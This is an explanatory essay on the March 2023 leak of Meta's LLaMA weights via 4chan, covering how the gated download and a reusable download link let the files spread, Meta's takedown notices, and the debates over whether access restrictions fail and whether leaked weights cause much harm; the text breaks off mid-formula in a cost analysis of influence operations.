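# The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and what it was taken to prove about AI security

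## What Meta released and how the weights got out

LLaMA is a family of four language models that Meta, Facebook's owner, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta intended the models for researchers and gave copies only to applicants it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan, after which anyone with a decent connection and enough disk space could download them. Vice, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

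People now often cite the leak in arguments about how AI companies should protect their models. Some take it as proof that restricting access does not work. Others note that little harm seems to have followed, and conclude that a leaked model is less dangerous than people had warned. Still others think that a leak by somebody inside an access programme has little bearing on whether a state could steal a model from a company that is trying to protect it. All of these readings depend on the details of what happened in March 2023, and people who cite the leak often get some of them wrong.

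### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guesses. After a trillion or more word fragments, the developer stops and saves the weights to a file, and anyone who has that file has the model.

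The weights are literally numbers. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper describing the models, lists sizes of 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, another word for weights. That makes 117.4 billion numbers, which should fill about 235 billion bytes at two bytes each. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes code as shawwn, measured the complete download at 235,164,838,073 bytes.

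Finding a model's weights is expensive. The four final training runs that Touvron and colleagues report took about 1.77 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics chip (GPU). At roughly two dollars an hour, the rental price Presser gave, they would cost about $3.5 million, excluding the months of earlier experiments. Copying the weights is much quicker. In *llama-dl*, the page for a download script he wrote, Presser (2023) logged 19 minutes and 21 seconds for all four models.

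The developer also cannot get a copy back. The holder runs the file on their own machine or a rented one and sends nothing to the developer, who therefore cannot see what the model is doing, correct it, or switch it off. The holder can change the model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They can also pass the file on, after which nobody knows how many copies exist.

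Companies can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With access through an application programming interface (API), a user's software sends text to the model on the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Vice pointed out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all kept their newest models behind an API or a consumer product in early 2023. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

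Meta released LLaMA as a gated download, choosing who could have the weights and sending each approved person a full copy under a licence. It had no more technical control over those copies than if it had published the weights, but it kept a legal claim against any recipient who broke the terms.

### The model

Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Its download script labels the third one 30B, as do many accounts of the leak. Meta trained the models between December 2022 and February 2023, entirely on publicly available text, two thirds of it from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

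Touvron and colleagues drew attention by reporting that LLaMA-13B, the second-smallest model, beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on most benchmarks. Their tables support this, though the margins are often small. LLaMA-13B leads on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which they give a GPT-3 score and trails on the other two. The lead is large on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1% against 60.5%), and tiny on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage (79.2% against 78.9%). On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The largest model, LLaMA-65B, performed about as well as the best models Google and DeepMind had described in print.

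GPT-3 was an old model to compare against by then, and LLaMA was not at the frontier. The same paper reports an MMLU score of 77.4% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, against 63.4% for LLaMA-65B. But LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. A model with 175 billion parameters needs a server with several expensive chips, while LLaMA-13B ran on a single chip.

Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights, although it described the release as open. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it was "publicly releasing" the model as part of its commitment to open science, and Touvron and colleagues described the models in their conclusion as "released openly". The weights came under a noncommercial research licence, which Meta said was meant to prevent misuse, and the company decided on access case by case. Academics could apply, as could people affiliated with government or civil society organisations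 and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. Meta also published the small program that runs the model, which anyone could download, but it needs the weights to work.

LLaMA was a base model, not a chatbot, although people often remember it as Meta's answer to ChatGPT. Meta had trained it to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Presser gave a reporter an example of the difference that March. Asking LLaMA what the theory of relativity is would not work well, because the model does not treat the words as a question to answer. The user had to write the beginning of an answer, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", and let the model continue.

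Many of the first people to try it did not know this and were disappointed. One asked about the meaning of life, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reprinted the reply, which starts with happiness and within three sentences gets to "I'm not really a party girl." Presser blamed part of the problem on Meta's sample code. He thought its default settings made the model's word choice too random and included no penalty for repetition, so the model would repeat itself.

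Meta had also not given LLaMA any safety training, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The *LLaMA Model Card*, the technical summary that came with the models, warns that LLaMA had not been trained with human feedback and so could produce toxic or offensive text and false information. Touvron and colleagues measured toxicity with a test in which the model completes about 100,000 text openings and an automatic scorer rates each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). LLaMA-65B averaged 0.128, which rose to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion. They also tested for stereotypes and truthfulness. The model card lists no evaluations of deliberate misuse, such as writing malware or planning an attack.

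The one partial exception is an experiment in which Meta's researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-65B to follow instructions and measured the effect on its exam scores (MMLU rose from 63.4% to 68.9%). This variant was not one of the four models Meta announced. So the leaked files contained no safeguards to remove, which matters when comparing them with the chat models that later developers published.

### From the application form to 4chan

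Applicants requested access through a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed web address. The applicant pasted the address into a small script named download.sh and ran it to fetch the files. These original instructions survive in a copy of the *LLaMA* code repository on GitHub.

Meta reviewed applicants before emailing them a signed address (a "presigned url" in Meta's script), but anyone who had the address could use it. The server holding the files checked that the signature was valid but not who was using the address. The recipient inserted the address on an empty line at the top of the script, which then substituted the name of each wanted file into it in turn. One address therefore gave access to the whole set, in all four sizes.

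The person who leaked the weights went by "llamanon". According to Analytics India Magazine, llamanon posted a torrent on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread where hobbyists tried out chatbots for role-play. A torrent distributes large files without a central server. Everyone who downloads the files also uploads pieces of them to others, so a company can't stop the distribution by getting one machine shut down.

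Sources disagree by a day about when the weights leaked. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the torrent to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also dates it to that Friday. Analytics India Magazine puts the post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday the 2nd. Time zones do not explain the gap, since that would have been late morning on Thursday in New York. Most likely, llamanon posted on Thursday and the link spread beyond 4chan on Friday, when reporters picked it up. The Indian magazine is also the least careful of the three (it misstates the share of Common Crawl in the training data, for instance), so its time may be wrong. Either way, the weights were out about a week after Meta announced them.

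The leaked files were real. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with Meta's official version and that they matched. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models in llamanon's post. Presser's script downloaded all four sizes, and when he pointed a torrent program at the folder, it began sharing the files immediately. Torrent programs check each piece against a fingerprint stored with the torrent before sharing it, so he took this as confirmation that his files were identical to the leaked ones.

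A user then opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and proposed adding the torrent link alongside the Google form. Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at the application process, which seems right. A second pull request offered another torrent with an alternate set of weights. Both proposals were visible on Meta's page, and people sometimes describe this as the leak appearing there, but anyone can open a pull request on a public project, and it changes nothing in the project until the owners accept it.

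### The link inside the torrent

Presser gave the best first-hand account of the next two days in an interview with The Verge on 6 March 2023, and later published the transcript under his user name, shawwn. He is not a neutral witness, since he did more than anyone else on record to spread the weights and was delighted about it. Some years earlier, he had also compiled Books3, a collection of books that Meta later used to train LLaMA.

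Presser says he began by downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he found a copy of Meta's download script among the files that had already arrived, with a working address still in it. The leaker had downloaded the weights in the normal way, by pasting the emailed address into the script, and had then included the script in the torrent. Presser tried the address, and the files came directly from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second, around 20 times as fast as the torrent. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model.

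Presser then posted the discovery on Twitter and put up a GitHub page, llama-dl, with a one-line command that handled the whole download. By his account, Meta disabled the address within two hours. In an early version of the page, he noted at 2:43 a.m. US Central time that Facebook had closed off the download, and at 3:58 he added that he had a replacement working. Other dated entries on the page place this on the night of 4 to 5 March.

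The replacement was a mirror, a second copy of the files on a server Presser chose. He already had the weights, so he only needed somewhere to put them. Hosting companies usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, and at 235 gigabytes per visitor the bill would soon have reached thousands of dollars. Presser used a new storage service from Cloudflare that had no such charge. He says he left a party to set up the mirror and that it took 90 minutes, though the times on his page suggest 75. He then changed the script to point to the mirror, and the command worked again. In his later test, the download took a little over an hour and a half, which was slower than from Meta's servers but still noticeably faster than the torrent.

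The torrent had been public for about two days before Meta disabled the address inside it, and Meta did so only after a popular tweet. Presser was shocked that nobody had noticed the script. Meta's staff had either not looked through the torrent's contents or had missed the script. By then, disabling the address made little difference, because the torrent did not depend on it.

Other parts of the transcript are guesswork, and Presser mostly says so. He did not think the leaker was a Meta employee, because Meta was sending links to outside researchers, one of whom could easily have passed the files on. He thought Meta could trace the leaker because the approval system "probably" generated a separate address for each recipient, so the company could check its list for the one in the torrent. He had no inside knowledge of that system. He also assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the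 weights through him, because a tweet had more than 140,000 views. That may well be true, but he gives no download count, and nobody could produce one for the torrent.

### What Meta did about it

Meta did not deny the leak. Several outlets carried a company statement, which The Verge attributed to Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI. It said that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. "Tried" understates what happened, since those people had clearly succeeded. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices because of the leak.

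At the same time its lawyers went after copies. From 6 March Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the site where most developers share AI models, and the company's staff posted notices on the pages concerned. One such notice, Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, records Meta's complaint of "unauthorized distribution" and asks both the uploader and Meta to explain themselves in public. The uploader answered that the page was "merely a dataset dump" and meant no infringement. An employee, osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, put the same text on a demonstration app built on the model, where somebody replied that another page that the notice mentioned was already dead. (Vice quoted this wording as coming from GitHub. It matches the Hugging Face notices, and the man who had shared it, Clement Delangue, was Hugging Face's chief executive, so the magazine probably confused the two sites.)

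Two weeks later, on 20 March, Meta also sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) about Presser's llama-dl. It filed the notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they remove material when the owner complains. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies GitHub users had made of the project infringed as much as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

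Those repositories all contained a script that told a computer where to find the weights, so removing them took away a convenient route but left the torrent as it was. Presser had written on his page in the first days that the torrent would stay available and that determined people could get the files regardless. Copyright notices work on companies that have an address and a legal department, but they do very little to stop thousands of private individuals from sending each other pieces of a file. Whether copyright covers model weights at all was also an open legal question.

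Even on the sites that cooperated, copies of the weights remained or reappeared. The Hugging Face notice concerned nyanko7's repository, *LLaMA-65B*. Its page was still up about a year after its creation, under a permissive-sounding "openrail" licence that Meta had not granted, though it is unclear whether the files were still there. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted the smallest model on a page named *llama 7b*, with a request that visitors use it only if Meta had approved them and they had lost their own copy. It had ten downloads in the previous month. In September 2026 the site also had *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, a conversion of the largest model to a current file format, compressed into several versions. The smallest was 13.7 gigabytes, about a tenth of the original size.

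The takedowns still affected people who cared about the rules. A company with something to lose would not build a product on files it had no licence for, and a university researcher still had to fill in the form. Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that this was the worst possible outcome, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it. He slightly underestimated the public's access, since ordinary hobbyists could find the torrent as easily as criminals could. But he was right that after 3 March, Meta's access rules mainly restricted people who were willing to follow them.

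### The leaker

The evidence indicates that someone Meta had trusted with a copy of the weights, or someone close to that person, made them public, though people sometimes describe the episode as theft or hacking. The address in the torrent was one that Meta had generated and emailed to a recipient under its own procedure, and the files came from the server where Meta had put them for recipients to download. Neither Meta nor any of the reporters who covered the leak in its first days described an intrusion.

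Meta's download address worked for anyone who had it, so llamanon might have been the approved applicant, or a friend or colleague to whom the applicant had forwarded the email or the files. Presser assumed that llamanon was the applicant. That is the simplest explanation, but it can't be checked against the coverage from March 2023, because nobody in it identified llamanon and Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

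It is also unclear whether Meta identified the leaker, though it very likely could have. The company disabled the address after Presser publicised it, and if each recipient had a separate address, as he supposed, Meta only had to look up the name. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left a unique identifier "in the leaked model", put there to catch leakers. The identifier was almost certainly the address in the script. There is reason to doubt that the weights contained one, because Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the official ones. If the match was exact, Meta had sent the same numbers to more than one person, without a forensic watermark (a hidden mark that differs in each copy of the weights and so identifies its recipient). The files alone could not then have identified anyone, and if the leaker had deleted one line from the script, Meta would have had to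 rely on whatever its server logs contained.

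## The reading that the leak proved access restrictions fail

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted the leak. At the end of February 2023 he drafted an item about LLaMA for his newsletter, Import AI, in which he offered to bet $100 that the weights would be "floating around on a torrent service" within six months. When the issue, *Import AI 319*, went out on Monday 6 March, the torrent was already circulating. Clark kept the bet and added a note about when he had written it. We have only his word for the date, but the prediction did not take much foresight. Meta was sending the weights to people who filled in a form, and Clark had the impression that it had approved "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", or roughly anyone with an American university account.

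Clark made the bet as an aside in a more serious argument. Nobody knows everything a new language model can do, so each model that spreads widely gives people another chance to discover a dangerous use. People who work on AI governance therefore tend to look for ways to control the models or the computers used to train them. Clark thought Meta had made this harder by shortening the delay between a leading company developing a capability and that capability reaching the "ungovernable open internet/ecosystem". He called this a kind of race to the bottom, and thought Meta had a commercial reason to take part, since openness distinguished it from its rivals, which include his own company, Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights. He added that he was not claiming the race was "necessarily bad per se" and that he expected people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA, but CyberScoop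 quoted his warning without this caveat.

In a tweet that gHacks' *Brace for impact* reprinted, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish remarked on how fast the leak had been, told people to expect a lot of personalised spam and phishing, and concluded, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." Strictly speaking, Meta had not open-sourced the weights, because people had to apply for access. Ladish's wording treats a gated download as equivalent to an open release, which is the point in dispute.

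The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, drew a narrower lesson that spring. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #4*, the leak demonstrated that "we don't yet have good ways to share AI models securely". The newsletter suggested that a developer could hide a distinctive behaviour in each copy of a model so that a leaked copy could be traced to its recipient, much as film studios mark the preview copies they send to critics. The developer could also encrypt the weights. On this view, Meta's plan to give researchers access before the general public was reasonable, but the company lacked the tools to carry it out.

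Some of the press went much further. *Meta's LLaMA leak*, in The Decoder, called secure deployment "more of a pipe dream" in its headline and suggested that once a technology exists, it will become publicly available.

### One defector is enough

These writers were reacting to news and did not set out a formal argument, but they seem to share one:

1. A gated download gives every approved person a complete copy of the weights.
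2. If one of them passes a copy on, anybody can get it.
3. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
4. So a gated download with many recipients ends up as open weights.

A company can often protect a secret by dividing it so that only a small group knows all of it. A gated download lacks this protection because every recipient gets the complete weights.

The claim that one defector is enough depends on how easy the files are to copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a widely read paper on AI governance, argues in a footnote that leaks of weights should be "frequent" because the files usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and people can share them easily and without trace. It cites LLaMA as evidence, which at 235 gigabytes only just fits that description. One leak can't establish that leaks are frequent, and the argument rests mainly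 on file size. That reasoning is good, but it shows only that leaking is easy for a recipient who wants to do it, not how many recipients want to.

The best-supported premise is that nobody can recall the copies. Seger and colleagues write that releasing a model has no "undo" function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds no way to roll back all copies of a model once its weights are publicly downloadable, because people will have stored the files or uploaded them elsewhere. Both are discussing deliberate publication, but the same applies to a leak, as Meta found when it sent takedown notices.

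The conclusion needs two qualifications. Leaked weights are not quite the same as open weights, because the developer's licence still binds anyone who cares about the law. Restricting access also delayed the weights' spread, if only by a week, and a longer delay could be useful. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 so it could see how people used the smaller versions before it released the larger ones. Whether restrictions hold for months or only days depends on how many people have access and how likely each of them is to leak.

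### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer gives the weights to *n* people, and each of them leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a particular recipient keeps the file private is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%. These are round numbers for illustration, as Meta has not said how many applicants it approved. The argument is most persuasive in a case like this, where the developer has chosen recipients so well that on average only one in a thousand would leak the weights, but it will still probably lose control of the model.

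The result changes a lot with the assumptions, however.

| Recipients | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. To give the weights to 1,000 people and keep the chance of a leak below 5%, a developer would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be less than about one in 19,500, and it is hard to see how anybody could vet applicants that well. But at the same 0.1% rate, a developer that shares a model under contract with ten outside laboratories faces a chance of around 1%. Both arrangements are gated downloads, but the argument that access restrictions fail is very strong against the large one and fairly weak against the small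 one.

The formula also assumes that recipients act independently, which they don't. They might all respond to the same thing, such as whether they believe the developer can trace a leaked copy. Suppose that nobody leaks if they all believe this, that each recipient leaks with probability 0.2% if they don't, and that the two situations are equally likely. Each recipient's overall probability of leaking is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 43%. If either everybody leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak is only 0.1%.

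Differences between recipients have the opposite effect. If 999 people would never leak and one certainly will, the average chance of leaking is again 0.1%, but a leak is certain. This seems closer to what happened with LLaMA, where most recipients were presumably academics who wanted to run experiments, and at least one copy reached somebody who posted on 4chan. It also suggests that carefully vetting the few doubtful applicants would do more to prevent leaks than reminding everybody about the licence, although the developer has to identify them first.

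The number of approved applicants also understates the number of people who could leak the weights. An applicant could forward Meta's email, and a researcher may keep the files on a machine that a whole department can use. If an outsider broke into that machine and posted the weights, this would be theft rather than a leak, but the weights would be just as public.

Finally, *p*, the chance that a given recipient leaks the model, depends on the period it covers. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking over a year, spread evenly, the chance that at least one of 1,000 leaks in the first week is only about 2%. LLaMA leaked after about a week. Either Meta had many more recipients than that, or they were much less reliable, or the temptation was concentrated in the first few days, when many people on hobbyist forums wanted the model. All three explanations are plausible, and we can't tell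 from the leak which is right, because 100 recipients at 1% produce nearly the same odds as 1,000 at 0.1%. A single leak is therefore poor evidence about how trustworthy researchers are in general, and the record of other limited releases is a better guide.

Seger and colleagues seem to have taken the argument in this more limited form. Although they expect leaks to be frequent, they recommend gated downloads for some purposes, such as outside safety testing and research collaborations. They want the developer to check who each recipient is, what they plan to do with the model and who funds them, and to keep records, as banks must with their customers. They would also put a unique fingerprint in each copy where feasible, and give weights only to researchers whose work requires them. These measures reduce both *n* and *p*. The fingerprint is hard to reconcile with the footnote's claim that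 people can share weights untraceably, though the claim is right about unmarked copies. Meta had an application form and a licence, but it apparently put no mark in the weights and, by Clark's account, was not very selective.

### Restrictions that do not hand out copies

The argument is about copies, so it does not apply when a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers only API access. Such a service may have millions of users, and some of them will certainly misuse it, but none of them has a copy of the weights to post on 4chan. In the formula, *n* becomes the number of employees who can reach the weights, a much smaller group that the company can monitor. The developer can also respond to misuse by closing accounts. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to how capable a model is, points out, it can also update the safeguards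 or withdraw the model altogether.

The Decoder's article undercuts its own headline by noting that OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and ChatGPT behind an interface and had so far managed their rollout successfully. By March 2023, Meta's restriction had failed within a week, while OpenAI's stricter one had held for nearly three years. "Access restrictions fail" is therefore too broad a conclusion, and "restrictions fail when many people are given the file" would be closer. The leak also has little bearing on weights that a developer shares with nobody. Those could still be stolen, but a thief would have to break in or recruit an insider, whereas llamanon only needed a working link.

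API access may be much safer, but Meta said it shared the weights because restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how and why large models work. Seger and colleagues, who are wary of open release, largely accept this. Researchers who want to measure how well a model answers questions can usually do it through an API. Those who study how to change a model's behaviour need to fine-tune it, which some APIs allow within limits. Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a model do, needs full or nearly full access to the weights. Outsiders using an API may also not know what they are testing. Seger and colleagues cite a team that left a comparison between two sets of OpenAI models out of an experiment because it could not tell whether both had started from the same base model.

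Seger and colleagues' preferred compromise is a research API, which gives trusted outsiders much deeper access than ordinary customers get while the weights stay with the developer. They acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had fully built one. If a research API can support most of the work researchers want to do, the leak is a good reason for a developer in Meta's position to stop sending out weights. If it can't, the developer has to weigh the lost research against the chance of a leak, and the right choice will depend on how dangerous the model is.

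These restrictions are also limited because a developer can keep its own weights secret but cannot stop another developer from publishing a similar model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and exploit software flaws, finds that open-weight systems matched each new level of performance within months of the first system to reach it. This happened without leaks, and it supports Clark's worry about diffusion better than the LLaMA leak does, since the leak released one model that was already behind the frontier. Even a restriction that works perfectly therefore only delays access to similar capabilities, and its value depends on how people use the delay.

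### Share less, or give up on control

Some people concluded from this argument that developers should stop giving out weights, while others concluded that attempts to control the technology were now pointless and that governments should turn to something else.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, were the most prominent people in the first camp. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", and they put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta had put so few protections in place that it "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely. This relies on the one-defector argument. If the leak was foreseeable, then Meta in effect chose an open release and should be judged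 as if it had published the weights on purpose. It could not excuse itself by blaming the person who broke the licence.

The letter asked for answers by 15 June. Several of its questions were very good. It asked how many researchers Meta had approved and on what criteria, and what Meta had done to stop a recipient from passing the model on. It also asked whether Meta had considered an API, or letting researchers run the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Meta's own machines, and whether it had a rule for when a model was too capable to release. Nobody can say how reckless the release was without knowing *n*, the number of approved researchers.

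The senators did not propose a ban on open models. They granted that access to a full model allows research that closed systems do not, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. They argued for control because a developer can, at least for now, update a centralised model when people abuse it. Their comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was weaker. They noted that ChatGPT would refuse to write a letter from a fake son asking for money, but LLaMA had no safety training because it was a base model for researchers. A better objection would have been that Meta sent such a model to so many people.

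Some developers had reached a similar view on their own. *BloombergGPT*, a March 2023 paper about a language model for finance, described application forms like Meta's as one way of limiting the risks of release, but noted that giving access only to selected researchers would not guarantee against a leak. Bloomberg had trained its model partly on its own collection of news and company filings, and its researchers worried that people would use the model to produce convincing imitations of them. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, expected the leak to discourage releases more generally. She told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release things if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology. She supported open research, and her complaint was with the leaker.

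*Open-Source LLMs*, a June 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo, describes how programmers took LLaMA and within weeks made versions that they could run, and even customise, on a laptop. Schneier and Waldo wrote that large companies might respond by keeping their models to themselves, "But it's too late." They argued that too many people in too many countries were working on these models for any government to dictate what research they could do. Governments could still regulate how people used the technology, they wrote, although this would only affect those who obey the law, and could offer prizes and other incentives to steer volunteers towards useful projects.

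Schneier and Waldo were right about models that had already leaked. No regulation was going to remove LLaMA from people's laptops, and a rule against modifying it would have been close to unenforceable. But they extended this argument to the technology in general, which the leak does not support. Hobbyists could adapt LLaMA cheaply because Meta had already paid to train it. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million at the time, and rising, which only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford. These were few enough for a government to regulate. Schneier and Waldo partly acknowledge that hobbyists depend on such developers when they say that open source is not very good at original innovations.

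Companies could still keep their weights private after the leak, and several leading developers do so for their best models. This has been less effective because other companies deliberately train and publish strong models, a choice that governments could in principle influence.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Someone can believe both that Meta lost control of LLaMA for good in March 2023 and that the developer of a much more dangerous model should not give it to a thousand people. The remaining disagreement is about whether such models were coming soon, and whether anyone could stop every capable developer from publishing them.

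### What Meta decided

Meta does not appear to have published a formal answer to the senators. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to an "open science-based approach" at a staff meeting the same week.

Others defended Meta. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than models volunteers had already published. He did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, and thought governments should usually regulate the uses of a technology rather than its availability. He also said that withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference, because an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just published a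 better model, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. This is a reasonable argument about LLaMA but a poor general one, since any developer could use it to justify publishing whatever its competitors were about to publish. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the letter itself, which he saw as an attempt to intimidate companies into closing their models without passing a law that would require it.

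If the letter was meant to deter Meta from releasing more models, it did not work. Later in June 2023, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported that the company was pressing ahead with a version that businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta went from fighting to take down copies of the first model to publishing the weights of the second within a few months.

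Meta dropped the application form but kept restrictions that it could enforce against other businesses. Under the Llama 2 licence, businesses with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model commercially, and nobody could use its output to train other language models. Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling the model open source.

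Meta was already committed to openness when it announced LLaMA, and the senators noted in their letter that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. Its release of Llama 2 was therefore not necessarily an admission that access restrictions had failed, though the timing fits that reading, and restricting access to a similar model after the leak would have offered little protection. The leak may only have removed a reason to hesitate. It also let Meta see, without any loss to itself, how much outside developers would do with a model once they had the weights.

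Three years later, Meta's policy is mixed. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and promised to publish those of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 soon. This was a partial return to openness after a period of closed models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) attributes that period to Meta having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than to concern about leaks.

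## The reading that leaked weights do little harm

If leaked weights do little harm, it matters much less that Meta could not get them back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, ten days after Meta's announcement. Many experts were then predicting an explosion of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it, though they said they could be wrong, and they took no position on whether developers should publish their weights. They mainly wanted people to stop citing undocumented harms to defend closed models, especially since the companies making that argument stood to profit from it.

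### The record before the leak

Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was only slightly less capable than LLaMA. The volunteer group EleutherAI had published GPT-J in 2021, and anyone could download it. People had been warning of a wave of malicious use for some time, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case apart from a research study.

They thought it unlikely that the misuse had happened without being reported, because so many other misuses had come to light. Students had handed in generated homework, and machine-written submissions had swamped a question-and-answer site and a science-fiction magazine. CNET had published investment advice full of errors. A university had sent its staff and students a generated message of condolence after a shooting.

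Narayanan and Kapoor called these cases non-malicious because the users wanted to save time or make money, whereas a malicious user intends to harm the person who receives the text. Non-malicious misuse does not depend on open weights. OpenAI can try to train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation, but it can't stop students from using it for essays. That cheating would have gone on whether or not LLaMA had leaked, so only malicious use could count against the leak.

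Malicious and non-malicious uses are hard to separate where money is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor listed search-engine spam as non-malicious and then discussed email spam alongside disinformation. A fraudster also wants to make money, but does it by harming the victim. A romance scam is plainly malicious, but a website full of generated product reviews could be classed either way, so whoever counts the malicious cases can change the total by reclassifying such examples.

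GPT-J's clean record is also a poor guide to LLaMA's risks if LLaMA was a large improvement on it. Presser, who was keen on the leak, told The Verge that LLaMA was much better than earlier open releases, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters. In shawwn's transcript he compares it to everybody having GPT-3 on a home computer. He was as relaxed about misuse as Narayanan and Kapoor were, but his reasons are hard to combine with theirs, because they thought criminals already had something much like LLaMA and he thought the leak was a milestone.

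### What limits a liar

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that cheaper text would help people spread lies. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is not the limit on influence operations. An operator also needs accounts that look real and readers who will believe the message, and a language model does not provide them.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought spam might be similar, because a scammer can easily write emails but has to find the tiny fraction of people who will fall for them. They cited a paper in which Cormac Herley argued that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. They later withdrew it as support after Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying how people use the internet in Nigeria, objected that Herley relied on thought experiments. She said that scammers had a practical reason to mention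 Nigeria, since they could not easily move money out of another country, and that their stories had become more plausible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor added a note about this, which is missing from the copy on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. If scammers do benefit from plausible stories, a program that writes them is useful to scammers.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to estimate what propagandists would save. From press reports about pay and quotas at Russian troll farms, he put the cost of a post written by hand at between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. With a language model, the worker only has to check drafts. If checking a draft is *α* times as fast as writing a post, running the model costs *c* dollars per draft, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, then each usable post costs,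 in dollars:

(0.44/*α* + *c*) / *p*
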